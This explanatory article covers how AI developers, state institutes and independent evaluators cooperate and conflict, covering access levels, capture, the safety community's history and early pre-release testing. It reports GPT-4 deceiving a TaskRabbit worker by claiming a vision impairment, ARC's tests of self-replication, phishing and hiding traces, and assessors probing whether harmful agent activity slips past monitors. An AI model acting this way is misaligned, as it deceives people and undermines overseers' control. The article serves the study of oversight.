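# Relations between AI developers, government AI institutes and independent safety organisations

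## The three kinds of organisation and what each needs from the others

A small number of companies train frontier AI models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time. Outsiders who want to know whether a model is dangerous, or whether its developer handles it with care, usually need the developer's help, because the company runs the model on its own machines and keeps the records. Government institutes, which states began to set up in 2023, and independent organisations, most of them nonprofits, try to answer these questions. Companies, institutes and independent organisations each have something the others cannot easily get elsewhere, and much of their cooperation and many of their disputes concern the terms on which they exchange these things.

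A developer is a company that trains frontier models, such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind. It has the model, the data and code behind it, the results of its own tests and the logs of how the model behaves in use. Holding these gives it control over outside inquiries. Developers largely decide what outsiders assess, who does the testing, who pays and what the public gets to read, according to Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*, a paper on bodies that governments would license to check AI systems.

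A developer cannot produce a believable verdict on its own product. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) gives two reasons. The first is that people who work closely together, even in good faith, come to share assumptions and keep their doubts to themselves. The second is that the firm judging whether a model is safe enough also has a commercial interest in releasing it before a rival does. Customers, insurers and ministries know this, so an outside assessment that they trust is worth money to the developer.

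A state institute is a government body that tests or studies frontier models. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) reports over 100 technical staff and £66 million in annual funding, according to Brundage and colleagues. Its US counterpart is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), an agency of the Commerce Department. Canada, Singapore and Kenya also have institutes. The main advantage of these institutes is access to unpublished government knowledge. NIST reports that the US institute convenes a taskforce on national security risks, which includes experts from the Defense, Energy and Homeland Security departments and the National Security Agency. These experts can tell whether a model's answer about a weapon reveals anything that matters, which a developer's own staff may be unable to do.

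A state can pass a law that obliges a company to give it access, but its AI institute usually lacks that authority and has to ask. The official page for the US body, NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, describes it as industry's main point of contact in the government for testing. SSTI, a US organisation concerned with innovation policy, reported when the centre had an earlier name that its tools included voluntary agreements with developers and evaluators. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) finds that Britain, Japan, Canada, Nigeria, Singapore and the European Union also build the capacity to test first and defer the obligations. An institute therefore relies on the authority of ministers or legislators when it negotiates, and they decide whether to enforce its requests.

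Governments can also put pressure on their institutes. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) describes CAISSI as tiny and says its staff report to the White House, so it is unclear what would happen to a finding that the White House disliked. Brundage and colleagues add that most governments struggle to hire and keep specialists, and they would prefer private auditors to do most of the work under public supervision. Several of them work for organisations that could do such audits, so they have an interest in the proposal, but the US centre's small size gives their point some support.

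Independent organisations are separate from both companies and governments. They can be divided into evaluators, advocacy groups and funders, which depend on developers in quite different ways.

Evaluators test models or review a developer's safety practices. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) does both, while Apollo Research concentrates on deception by models and SecureBio on biological risks. These organisations are small. Brundage and colleagues put METR at 21 to 50 staff and Apollo at 15 to 20, and guess that the whole field, including state institutes, has a few hundred people. Evaluators have little to evaluate unless developers give them access to models, and little reason to do the work unless developers also let them publish the results.

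Advocacy groups such as Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), Encode and PauseAI try to change law, company conduct or public opinion. Their typical work includes commenting on government policy. In *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, for example, MacKenzie quotes ARI's president praising the US institute's focus on testing models. Such comments don't require access to unreleased models, but advocates do need facts, and most facts about what happens inside a developer come from the developer or from evaluators and institutes it has given access.

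Funders pay for much of this work, and two of the larger ones are Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) and the Survival and Flourishing Fund. Brundage and colleagues write that organisations that assess AI are funded by both philanthropy and payments from developers. A grant can therefore allow an evaluator to turn down a developer's fee. Funders don't need anything from developers day to day, but a funder's donors may have financial ties to a developer. For example, Jaan Tallinn, a main donor behind the Survival and Flourishing Fund, was an early investor in Anthropic.

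| Kind of organisation | What it holds | What it lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | The models, training data, internal test results and usage logs; the staff who understand them | A verdict on itself that others will believe; classified knowledge about weapons and attackers |
| State institute | Classified knowledge; public money; the backing of a government that could legislate | Frontier models of its own; in most cases, power to compel a test; enough specialists; distance from politics |
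| Evaluator | Technical skill; independence; public credibility, which rests on both | Assured access, time and computing power; a secure right to publish |
| Advocacy group | Freedom to criticise; a public voice and contacts among legislators | Inside information; technical evidence of its own |
| Funder | Money that need not come from developers | Direct knowledge of the models; any formal say over developers |

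Some of these needs don't involve developers. According to NIST, the US institute has a research agreement with OpenMined, a nonprofit that builds tools for studying data without the owner having to hand it over. In this case, the government lacks expertise that the nonprofit has.

### First-party, second-party and third-party evaluation

Writers usually describe an evaluation's independence from the developer as first-party, second-party or third-party. *Outsider Oversight* (2022) defines these terms as auditors use them. In a first-party audit, a company examines its own product. In a second-party audit, the examiner is a customer, such as a city buying software, or someone the customer hires. In a third-party audit, it is an ostensibly independent body, typically one that works to standards fixed in advance. Writers on AI have changed the meaning of the second term slightly. *FLARE-AI*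 (2026) and *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) use "second-party evaluation" to mean work by the developer's own contractors.

Bommasani and colleagues see three advantages in third parties. Thousands of people are willing to take part, far more than any company could employ. They come from more places and disciplines, so they notice what a company's staff would miss. They also have no commercial or contractual ties to the developer.

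The last condition is hard to meet. An evaluator who wants to see an unreleased model generally has to sign a contract first, paid or not, and Brundage and colleagues report that the terms of these contracts rarely become public. *Outsider Oversight* notes that many people would call a paid consultant a third party, even though the payment may mean that the consultant's work does not count as external oversight. Kalkar and colleagues go further, arguing that the developer controls the terms whether it invites evaluators in or hires them. A report labelled "third-party" may therefore be less independent than it sounds, and a careful reader will still want to know who paid for it and who could have stopped its publication.

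*Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) offers a stricter definition that does not depend on counting parties. Evaluators are independent if they can choose their methods, interpret their results and communicate them without undue influence from the developer or from whoever supplies the computers and model access. They must also be able to run and repeat the tests themselves, and to keep doing so over time. Taking part in a test is not enough to meet this definition. In one joint test of AI agents by several state institutes, Kenyan researchers wrote new tasks on fraud and phishing, translated test data into Kiswahili and were credited as co-authors. Singapore and Britain led the exercise, no document shows Kenya running a model, and it is not known whether Kenya could have repeated the test alone.

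### Degrees of access

How much an outsider can find out depends on how much access the developer gives them. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) classifies the possible kinds of access in detail, with the benefit and risk of each.

Evaluators with the least access test the model as any customer could, by sending questions through a public interface and reading the replies. This shows what ordinary users will encounter, including some of the tricks that get round the safeguards. It is a poor guide to the worst the model could do, because safeguards hide part of its ability and limits on the number of requests can leave too few answers for sound statistics. The developer may also change the model during the test without telling anyone, and the test takes place when the product is already on sale. Some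 evaluators get the same kind of interface before release, which solves the timing problem but leaves most of the others.

Evaluators can use a version of a model with the safeguards removed, often called a "helpful-only" model, to find out what the model can do when the public version refuses to answer. If the public version declines to explain how to make a virus more infectious, the refusal doesn't show whether it has expert knowledge of the subject or none at all. A helpful-only version has not been trained to refuse, so its answer shows which is true, and comparing the two versions shows how effective the safeguards are. Sharing such a model is a risk for the developer, because a dishonest evaluator could use it to help with a cyberattack.

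The next need is the raw reasoning text, the intermediate steps that many models write out before they answer. Users often see only a summary of this text, or nothing. The full text can show whether a model scored badly because it lacked the ability or because it was avoiding the task. It can also contain plans that the final answer leaves out, or signs that the model has recognised that it is being tested. The text is evidence of how the model reached its answer, but it isn't guaranteed to be an accurate record.

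Evaluators sometimes ask for a look at the model's internal numbers as well, and a little arithmetic shows why. Imagine a harmful reply that a model gives once in 10,000 attempts. An evaluator who asks 1,000 times will miss it about nine times out of ten, since 0.9999 multiplied by itself 1,000 times is roughly 0.90. If the developer discloses the probability that the model assigns to each possible next word, the evaluator can estimate the risk of that reply without waiting for it to turn up. The same figures can help someone work out the model's size and design, which developers like to keep secret. (The classifications disagree about the order of these steps. Charnock and colleagues group reasoning text and helpful-only models with ordinary questioning from outside, while Brundage and colleagues place both further in.)

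Internal documents let an outsider check what the developer says about itself. For example, a developer might confirm only that the results of its own safety tests do not contradict the evaluator's. It could also disclose its methods, sample sizes and margins of error, or hand over full reports and transcripts. An evaluator would need those reports and transcripts to discover that a reassuring score came from a weak test. Training records indicate which dangerous subjects the model had a chance to learn. An evaluator who has read the complete safety report can also tell the public whether the cuts in the published version were reasonable.

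Outside assessors can learn things on site that no file contains. In *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, Charnock, Williams and colleagues (2026) use the term "embedded assessment" for a review in which outsiders get employee-like access, usually in the developer's offices. They are mainly concerned with the AI agents that developers use for their own research. A remote tester can read that a monitoring system watches those agents, but someone in the building can try to slip harmful activity past the monitor, see whether it raises an alarm, and find out whether anybody reads the alarm. Talking to staff also makes it easier to follow up unexpected findings. Inspectors already work on site in nuclear power, banking and meat production. Developers worry about visitors seeing secrets unrelated to their task, although sensitive material is in some respects safer if it never leaves the premises.

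The time allowed for testing affects all of this. The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which developers may sign to show that they comply with EU law, treats 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations. Apollo Research and UK AISI had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5, an Anthropic model. With so little time, evaluators mostly run the tests they already have. But during a longer window the developer may keep changing the model, so the version on sale may differ from the one the evaluators examined.

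### Positive-sum, zero-sum and capture

A relation is positive-sum if all sides can gain together. For example, when a manufacturer pays an independent laboratory to test a toaster, the buyer gets one that is less likely to catch fire, and the manufacturer sells more because shoppers trust the laboratory's mark. Bommasani and colleagues hope for a similar "race to the top" in AI, in which companies compete on safety because outsiders publicly verify their safety measures. They also think that disclosure is still so poor that developers could disclose much more with little or no harm to themselves.

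A relation is zero-sum if one side's gain is the other's loss. Dealings between a developer and an evaluator are usually only partly zero-sum. Both benefit from finding a dangerous flaw before release, but they may not both benefit from an extra week of testing that delays the launch. If they disagree about whether a paragraph should stay in the published report, only one of them can get its way.

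Capture is the process by which an overseer comes to serve the interests of those it oversees. For example, an accountant whose income depends on a few large clients may grow reluctant to question their books. Brundage and colleagues cite the collapses of Enron and Wirecard as examples of the consequences. Money is not the only thing that can influence AI evaluators. Adan and colleagues, drawing on earlier work by the researcher Meredith Whittaker, describe an unspoken pressure to avoid findings that might endanger future access. Kalkar and colleagues worry about social ties. Evaluators and developers' staff often share friends, professional networks and ideas about which risks matter, so some questions may never occur to either group. These arguments about incentives and habits are hard to prove in any single case because outsiders cannot see what an evaluator decided not to write.

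## Up to 2022: a shared community and the argument over cooperating with developers

Many of the ties between developers and their outside overseers are older than the organisations. In the 2000s and 2010s, the people who most feared advanced AI were often friends, donors or housemates of the people who set out to build it, and sometimes were the same people. They belonged to a loose network, usually called the AI safety community, that overlapped with effective altruism, a movement that looks for the most effective ways to do good. The community's main concern was alignment, the problem of getting an AI system to pursue the goals its designers intend. Its members called research that makes AI more powerful "capabilities" work and argued about how friendly to be with the companies doing it.

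### Founders, funders and housemates

Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, had written a doctoral thesis on superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human. When he and Demis Hassabis needed money for their company, Legg took Hassabis to the Singularity Summit, a conference for people who expected such machines. According to *Book Review*, an essay on Sebastian Mallaby's history of DeepMind, Legg introduced Hassabis there to Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on the dangers of AI. Yudkowsky introduced them both to the financier Peter Thiel, who became DeepMind's first investor. Jaan Tallinn, who later funded much safety work, has said his fund invested in later rounds and ended up with about 1% of the company.

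OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit with the mission of building safe AI and spreading its benefits widely. When it approached Open Philanthropy about money for safety research, the funder made a larger proposal. It would give $30 million over three years, and its executive director, Holden Karnofsky, would join OpenAI's board and oversee safety and governance with one other member. Open Philanthropy's *OpenAI general support* (2017), which OpenAI staff reviewed before publication, says that Karnofsky planned to visit about once a week and to argue for more alignment research. It also discloses that two OpenAI researchers, Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, advised Open Philanthropy and lived in the same house as Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela.

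Dario and Daniela Amodei, by then vice-presidents at OpenAI, left to found Anthropic, and at least nine other OpenAI employees joined them, as AI Business reported in *Eleven OpenAI Employees Break Off to Establish Anthropic, Raise $124 Million* (2021). Tallinn led the first funding round, and Dustin Moskovitz, the Facebook co-founder whose fortune pays for most of Open Philanthropy's grants, also invested. Anthropic's announcement (2021) listed the team's earlier research, including GPT-3, a landmark in capabilities, and *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, an early agenda for safety research. Sam Bankman-Fried, then head of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX and a well-known effective altruist, led the next round in 2022, in which Tallinn invested again. Anthropic had about 40 staff at the time.

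People still move from funders to developers. Joe Carlsmith, who wrote reports on power-seeking AI as a senior adviser at Open Philanthropy (Forethought, *Joe Carlsmith*), went to Anthropic in November 2025. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, he explains that his new job was to help design the character of Claude, Anthropic's model. He accepted shares in the company and planned to live so that he could afford to leave or see the shares lose their value, but he acknowledged that some risk of distorted incentives remained. A reader objected that someone in that role might have to conclude that further training was unsafe, and shouldn't stand to lose a fortune by saying so. Carlsmith's precaution only partly answers this objection, because a large sum can sway even people who don't need it.

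### The case for cooperation

In 2022 the blogger Scott Alexander asked readers to imagine a "fossil fuel community" in which Exxon did fossil fuel capabilities, Greenpeace did fossil fuel safety, and everyone went to the same parties. He wrote that AI safety worked this way. He defended most of the arrangement, even though the comparison makes it look absurd, and his reasons overlap with those that Open Philanthropy had given five years earlier.

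The main argument for cooperating with developers is that researchers have to study the most capable systems to learn how they fail, and developers own those systems. Open Philanthropy expected companies to become essential to technical safety research, especially if industry overtook the universities. By 2022, according to Alexander, developers were funding their safety teams well and giving them the latest models. The best objection is that developers can withdraw this support, and researchers who depend on access may soften their criticism to keep it. Evaluators still have this concern.

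People inside a company may also be able to change what it does. Hassabis had said it might be best to pause as superintelligence came near, so that scientists could analyse the systems in minute detail. Colleagues who shared that view would be well placed to hold him to it. Alexander also knew of a team that was trying to get developers to adopt a common policy on publishing dangerous results, and the companies were listening to its proposals.

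Open Philanthropy planned to ask whether its partnership had produced "concrete differences in OpenAI's activities". That is the right test of what insiders achieved, but it is hard for outsiders to apply, because boards meet in private and nobody can observe what OpenAI would have done without Karnofsky on its board. Insiders and critics can therefore sincerely disagree about whether insiders made a difference.

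Finally, Alexander argued that hostility could backfire. He thought most AI researchers in 2022 were neutral or mildly positive about safety, and that a campaign against their profession could make them see safety advocates the way Texas oilmen see environmentalists. Shaming companies would also do the most harm to those capable of shame, which he took to be DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. If they slowed down, less careful rivals would take the lead. He asked whether readers would rather superintelligence were reached by OpenAI in 2040, Facebook in 2044 or China in 2048.

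The argument depends heavily on those dates, which Alexander admitted he had made up. If the choice were between 2030 and 2060, thirty more years of alignment research might matter more than who built advanced AI first. The argument also assumes that the careful companies will still be careful when they build it. And groups can influence a company without being friendly to it. Animal welfare groups, for example, attack food producers in public while negotiating with them in private, and the attacks give the producers a reason to settle.

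### The case against it

The first complaint about the OpenAI grant was that it gave OpenAI a public endorsement as a safety venture, which was more valuable than the money. Hoffman (2017), in *An OpenAI board seat is surprisingly expensive*, counted the grant as larger than all of Open Philanthropy's other AI safety grants combined. Yet he doubted that the sum meant much to OpenAI, so he concluded that OpenAI was getting the endorsement from the deal. Such an endorsement can help a company recruit people who would otherwise have stayed away or opposed it.

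Open Philanthropy could answer that the partnership gave legitimacy to safety research as well as to OpenAI. It expected the partnership to raise the field's profile and improve careers in it, at a time when many AI researchers considered the subject eccentric. But OpenAI could use the prestige it gained for any purpose, including speeding up its capabilities work.

Critics also say that cooperation sped up the race. Safety-minded people helped to found or finance three companies that then competed with one another, and Alexander himself thought that creating OpenAI had probably started a race with DeepMind. Defenders reply that somebody would have built these systems anyway, perhaps with less care. They can add that Open Philanthropy announced its grant more than a year after OpenAI's launch, so the grant did not create the company. Neither side can test its claim, but the defence is more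 convincing for a single grant than for all the founding, funding and staffing taken together.

Members of the community have come to share some of this regret. For *Big Picture AI Safety*, McLean (2024) interviewed 17 AI safety experts between March 2023 and February 2024 and asked what mistakes the movement had made. Among the more common answers, some experts said that it had fed the race by supporting the leading companies, and others said that it had campaigned for an unhelpful pause in AI development. McLean warns that the sample was not representative. It included nobody from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky co-founded and whose views are among the most pessimistic.

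The third complaint is that a partner that will never walk away has little bargaining power and can get only what the other side is already willing to give. Open Philanthropy was comfortable with the size of its grant partly because OpenAI had significant money from elsewhere. That other funding kept OpenAI from depending on one donor, but it also meant that Open Philanthropy could not achieve much by threatening to withdraw its support. Defenders of cooperation answer that a small group of researchers had little to threaten with, so building goodwill was the better strategy. This argument was more convincing in 2017, when few voters or politicians had heard of the problem, than it is now.

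The disagreement has since reached the developers' own staff. In 2026 an Anthropic engineer, Jacob Coxon, resigned and accused OpenAI and Anthropic of "gambling with our lives". Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly agreed about the danger and put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade above 10% (Newport, *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*). The two men seem to agree about the risk but disagree about whether someone who holds that view should work at a developer.

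### Power-seekers and two camps

Both sides of this argument focused mostly on the companies. In *Towards more cooperative AI safety strategies* (2024), Richard Ngo, who worked at OpenAI but wrote in a personal capacity, considered how the safety community looks to everyone else. He called the community "structurally power-seeking", meaning that it tends to act in ways that greatly increase its power, whatever its motives. It raises a lot of money, seeks influence in governments and companies, recruits students, gives jobs and grants to people who share its worries, and tries to keep research and models from being released. An outsider can't easily tell whether someone does these things to save the world or for personal gain.

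Ngo thought the community did this more than most advocacy groups because it judges actions by their consequences, feels unusual urgency and focuses on elites. He expected others to push back, pointing to attacks on billionaire philanthropy, conspiratorial press coverage and the growth of a movement for open-source AI. He advised the community to work on legitimacy, for example by informing the public, and to care more about whether decision-makers are competent than whether they already worry about AI. He also warned against believing that it is one's job to *ensure* a good outcome, because this belief draws people into controlling others.

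Ngo concedes that no movement achieves anything without power. His claim that this one seeks more than most is an impression, and he does not compare it with, say, environmental groups. A later reviewer gave the essay a score of zero for a different reason. The reviewer thought American politics will polarise any issue that becomes prominent enough, so a more cooperative manner would not have kept AI safety from being polarised. Political spending in recent years lends some support to that view. Even so, Ngo identified a drawback that the debate about developers tends to miss, which is that a close alliance between wealthy donors and leading companies may be cooperative for everyone in it but look like a cartel to outsiders.

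The next year Max Tegmark, a physicist and campaigner, argued in *Which side of the AI safety community are you in?* (Tegmark, 2025) that there was no longer a single community. He distinguished Camp A, who think superintelligence is inevitable and want their own company or country to build it first and safely, from Camp B, who think nobody should be racing to build it. Camp A tends to favour voluntary commitments, and Camp B wants binding standards like those for medicines. In 2023 people from both camps, including Sam Altman, Hassabis and Dario Amodei, had signed a one-sentence statement on the risk of extinction. A 2025 statement called for a prohibition on superintelligence until it was safe and had public support. Tegmark personally invited the heads of all the leading US developers to sign it, and none did.

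Tegmark did not think a person's employer determined their camp. Someone at a top company had told him that only fear for their career kept them from signing. He therefore invited employees to promise to sign if a certain number of colleagues also did, so that nobody would have to go first.

Some readers thought that the division would harden the hostility it described, and that it lumped together people who never want superintelligence and people who would accept it once it was safe. Camp B's defenders answered that, for now, both groups want to stop the race. An OpenAI employee objected that superintelligence has no agreed definition and that a ban would drive the work into secrecy. The employee also doubted that signing would hurt anyone's career at OpenAI. A reader closer to Camp A asked how a treaty could be enforced while Russia was at war and China was threatening Taiwan.

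One supporter of the statement pointed out that scientists had paused some genetic engineering research in 1975 without any law. That pause involved a small profession with far less money at stake, so it does little to answer the question about enforcement. The two camps still help explain disputes over cooperation, because a person in Camp A can see a well-run safety test as progress, while a person in Camp B may see it as help for a project that should stop.

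### When the same two parties gain together and when they don't

Some of this disagreement disappears when people specify which decision they are discussing. For example, a developer and a nonprofit evaluator might consider jointly testing a new model. If there is a 10% chance that the model has a flaw that would cost the developer $200 million in lawsuits and repairs, and the test finds such a flaw half the time, the test saves the developer $10 million on average (10% × 50% × $200 million). If the test costs $200,000 to run, the developer gains $9.8 million on average. The evaluator also gains, because it wants to protect the public, so the decision to run the test is positive-sum.

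Now suppose the model passes. The evaluator wants to delay the release so that hospitals and schools can prepare, but each week of delay costs the developer $5 million in sales. The developer always prefers an earlier date and the evaluator a later one, so any change of date makes one of them worse off. They are therefore in pure conflict over the date, even though both have just benefited from cooperating.

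Whether the two disagree about a delay also depends on how they would use it. The first pass lowers the chance of a hidden flaw from 10% to about 5.3%. If they used an extra week to run a second, equally good test, it would save the developer about $5.3 million on average, slightly more than the $5.2 million cost of the week and the test, so both would want that first week of delay. A second pass lowers the chance to about 2.7%. Another test would then be worth only $2.7 million to the developer, so the two would disagree again about further delay.

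The parties can also bargain over the test and the date together. If the evaluator refuses to take part in the first test unless the developer adds a week for preparation, the developer still comes out $4.8 million ahead and should agree. If the evaluator demands two weeks, the developer loses $200,000 and should refuse. But even the one-week demand works only if the developer believes the evaluator would walk away, and critics say the safety community gave up the power to make that threat credible.

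An evaluator in Camp B might not want the test at all, because a pass could help the developer raise money for a more dangerous model, and the evaluator could lose more from that than it gains by finding flaws in the current one. People who call the whole relationship positive-sum or zero-sum are therefore often answering different questions. Some are thinking about a test, and others about a launch date or whether anyone should build the next model.

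### Tripartism: giving a third party a seat

The debate so far has been about two parties, but older work on regulation offers a way to cooperate with an industry and still guard against capture. Ayres and Braithwaite's *Tripartism* (1991), which became a chapter of their book *Responsive Regulation*, proposes adding a public-interest group as a third party alongside the regulator and the firm.

Ayres and Braithwaite point out in *Responsive Regulation* (1992) that the conditions that foster trust between a regulator and a firm also help the firm to capture the regulator. They cite a study of 96 Australian agencies, which found that enforcement was more cooperative where an agency oversaw few companies in a single industry, where the same inspectors kept returning, and where many inspectors had worked in that industry. Oversight of frontier AI has most of these features.

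They borrow an example about sulphur pollution from the political scientist John Scholz to show why cooperation is worth having. In it, a firm can cooperate or evade the rules, and the agency regulating it can be flexible or enforce every rule strictly.

| | Flexible agency | Strict agency |
|---|---|---|
| Firm cooperates | 100 tons removed; firm pays $2 million | 125 tons removed; firm pays $4 million |
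| Firm evades | 50 tons removed; firm pays $1 million | 75 tons removed; firm pays $3 million |

This is a prisoner's dilemma. In a single round, the firm always saves money by evading, and the agency always removes more sulphur by being strict. If both do so, they end up with 75 tons and a $3 million bill, which is worse for each than cooperation. When they meet repeatedly, the agency can do better by starting flexible, punishing evasion and forgiving a firm that returns to cooperation.

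Capture spoils this strategy by weakening the agency's will to punish. Ayres and Braithwaite represent it as a weight, α, that the agency comes to place on the firm's interests:

agency's new payoff = (1 − α) × its old payoff + α × the firm's payoff

To simplify, suppose the firm's payoffs mirror the agency's, so that successful evasion is worth 125 to the firm and 50 to the agency, while strict enforcement against an evader leaves each with 75. At α = 1/3, tolerating evasion is worth 2/3 × 50 + 1/3 × 125 = 75 to the agency, the same as punishing it. With any more sympathy, the agency lets the firm cheat. But sympathy also makes the agency less inclined to demand more of a firm that already cooperates, so they regard some capture as beneficial and want to prevent only the kind that lets evaders go unpunished.

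Their remedy gives a public-interest group the right to see all the information the regulator sees, take part in negotiations between the regulator and the firm, and sue or prosecute under the same law as the regulator. The right to sue makes the others take the group seriously in negotiations. A firm that wants to cheat must now win over the group as well as the agency, and some activists can't be won over at any price. If cheating is worth $3 million and each overseer costs $2 million to capture, the firm profits if it has to capture one but not if it has to capture both.

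The most familiar example is workplace safety. Reforms in most Australian states allowed elected union representatives to accompany the government inspector, attend the meetings that followed, read the reports and take enforcement action themselves if the inspector did not.

Ayres and Braithwaite argue that tripartism needs more than legal rights. It fails where the weaker party has no base of power or information, so the state may have to pay for technical experts. The group's position must also be contestable. Its members must be able to vote out leaders who get too close to the firm, and rival groups must be able to replace it, which requires that many people can learn what deals it has made.

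The most serious objection is that a firm can capture the group too. *Tripartism* accepts that this has often happened, but argues that contestability helps because rival groups can challenge a captured one. Choosing the group is also a problem. Critics complained of a "closed shop" when the US Environmental Protection Agency negotiated rules with selected parties. *Tripartism* mentions proposals to let voters decide, either through party platforms or by giving every citizen vouchers to spend on groups they trust.

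Others worry that the group will be too zealous. Scholz found that workplace safety enforcement in 34 US states was less effective where labour was more involved. Ayres and Braithwaite reply that poor enforcement may have caused the complaints he used to measure involvement. They also argue that excluding a group makes it more zealous, since a group that can't tell whether a firm is cheating does best to demand punishment every time. *Self-interest and responsive regulation* argues more broadly that the pair underestimate the subtle ways interest groups exert influence. Ayres and Braithwaite call their own case purely theoretical and ask for trials in practice.

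Karnofsky's seat on OpenAI's board gave a safety funder information and a voice, but it was not tripartism, because no regulator was involved, the funder had no right to enforce a law, and no rival group could compete for the seat. The shared origins of the AI safety community also weaken the argument that each extra overseer makes capture harder. That argument depends on the firm having to win over each overseer separately, whereas people who have lived together, funded one another and read the same blogs may already agree. Ayres and Braithwaite would also accept a self-interested third party. They suggest that car rental firms could help enforce quality standards for cars, because they know the product and suffer from its defects. Insurers or large business customers might do the same for AI if they had the necessary information and rights.

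## 2023 and 2024: the first outside tests, the state institutes and the voluntary agreements

In 2022 outsiders who worried about AI influenced developers mostly through friendships, jobs and the occasional board seat. Over the next two years, developers began to let outsiders test new models before release, first a small nonprofit and then the British and American governments. Newer arrangements have since replaced most of the early ones, but several later disputes concern terms that the parties first settled or left vague in this period.

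### ARC Evals and GPT-4

OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and released it in March 2023. In between, it asked more than 50 outside experts in fields including chemistry, law and cybersecurity to help look for dangers. Some came from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit Paul Christiano founded after leaving OpenAI. Beth Barnes, who led ARC's evaluation team, had worked at both OpenAI and DeepMind, so these evaluators belonged to the same small community as the developers. Her team, ARC Evals, later became METR.

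ARC tested whether GPT-4 could keep itself running and make copies of itself without human help. A program that can earn money, rent a server and install a copy of itself there would be hard to switch off. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) lists some of the tasks ARC tried, such as tricking a particular person into giving up a password, setting up another language model on a new server, and hiding traces of activity.

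ARC built a simple program that ran the model in a loop. The model wrote out its reasoning and proposed an action, and the program carried it out and added the result to the model's next prompt. The model could also run code and hand parts of a task to copies of itself.

In the best-known episode, the model needed someone to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle websites use to keep out bots, and messaged a worker on TaskRabbit, a site for hiring people to do odd jobs. The worker asked, half joking, whether it was a robot. Prompted to reason out loud, the model wrote that it should not reveal that it was a robot and should make up an excuse. It then told the worker that it had a vision impairment, and the worker supplied the answer. Barnes explained in *Crash Testing GPT-4* that a person did the browsing for the model, following instructions such as "Browser, click on this", because ARC had no good way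 to connect it to the internet. Her team thought this was fair because working browser tools were clearly on the way, and they arrived within months.

ARC's access had two larger gaps. It had early versions of GPT-4 but never the released version, which could handle longer texts and solved some problems better. It also had no permission to fine-tune the model, which means training it further on examples of a task. Without fine-tuning, a model's refusals can hide what it is able to do. Barnes's team tried to make up for this by hand. Sometimes they had the model suggest several next steps and picked the best one, or corrected errors that they thought fine-tuning would remove, and then checked whether the model could finish the task.

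ARC concluded that the versions it tested were ineffective at replicating on their own. OpenAI acknowledged in its report that judging the released model reliably would require ARC to test that version and do its own fine-tuning. ARC had done neither when GPT-4 went on sale.

Kinniment, Sato and colleagues published the team's methods nine months later in *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks* (2023). They gave 12 tasks to four AI agents, three built on versions of GPT-4 and one on Anthropic's Claude, and the agents completed only the easiest tasks. One agent, which had to obtain the password of a Harvard student who had consented, researched a different person with the same name and wrote its phishing message for them. The researchers still warned that the tests could not rule out agents succeeding in the near future. Their caution was justified, since AI agents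 have improved greatly since then.

By May 2024 METR was trying to correct the impression that ARC had approved GPT-4, which a reader could easily have taken from OpenAI's report. In *Clarifying METR's Auditing Role*, it wrote that it should not be considered to have audited GPT-4 or Claude. It had run informal pilots and research collaborations under nondisclosure agreements. It had no right or duty to tell anyone outside the companies what it found, and there was no formal expectation that its findings would affect a release. METR wanted formal arrangements with guaranteed access but did not yet have any.

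The correction mattered because people who believe an independent evaluator is watching may take its silence as good news. Under these contracts, METR's silence was not evidence of anything, since it had no right to announce a bad result either. Another reason METR declined the title of auditor was that its priority was to develop better tests, which it was happy for governments or other organisations to use.

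### Promises in Washington and London

In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, made voluntary commitments to the White House. They promised to test their systems before release, partly with independent experts, for risks such as helping users with biological weapons or cyberattacks. They also promised to share information about risks with governments and one another, and to protect unreleased models from theft. These promises applied only to models more powerful than those already on the market. The commitments did not specify who the independent experts would be, how much time they would get or what they could publish.

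Britain had already sought a more concrete commitment. In May 2023 the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, met the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic in Downing Street. According to TIME's *Inside the U.K.'s Bold Experiment in AI Safety* (2025), he got each of them to agree to let a government task force test their latest models before release. In June he announced that they would give "early or priority access to models for research and safety purposes", though his staff were still trying to work out what that meant.

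Officials first asked the companies for their models' weights, the numbers that a model learns in training and that make up the model. With the weights, the government could have run the models on its own computers and studied how they worked inside. The companies would not consider this, because anyone who stole the weights would have the model, and other governments would have asked for the same thing. Officials then realised that they could run their planned tests through a chat interface, so they dropped the request and privately conceded that they should never have made it. They also decided that staying on good terms with the companies was far more important than pressing them, because the companies could end the access at any time.

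A second argument was about who could watch the tests. If the models stayed on company computers, employees might be able to see the government's questions and adjust a model to pass. The companies agreed to keep no logs of the tests and not to make individual testers identify themselves. The testers would not type classified information into the models. Geoffrey Irving, the chief scientist of the institute that grew out of the task force, told TIME that they could ask about a harmless virus instead, because a model that can give detailed advice on experiments with one can do so for a dangerous virus too. That is a sensible workaround, but it reduces governments' main advantage as testers, which is their access to classified information. Officials could use that information to choose questions and judge answers, but they could not include it in the questions.

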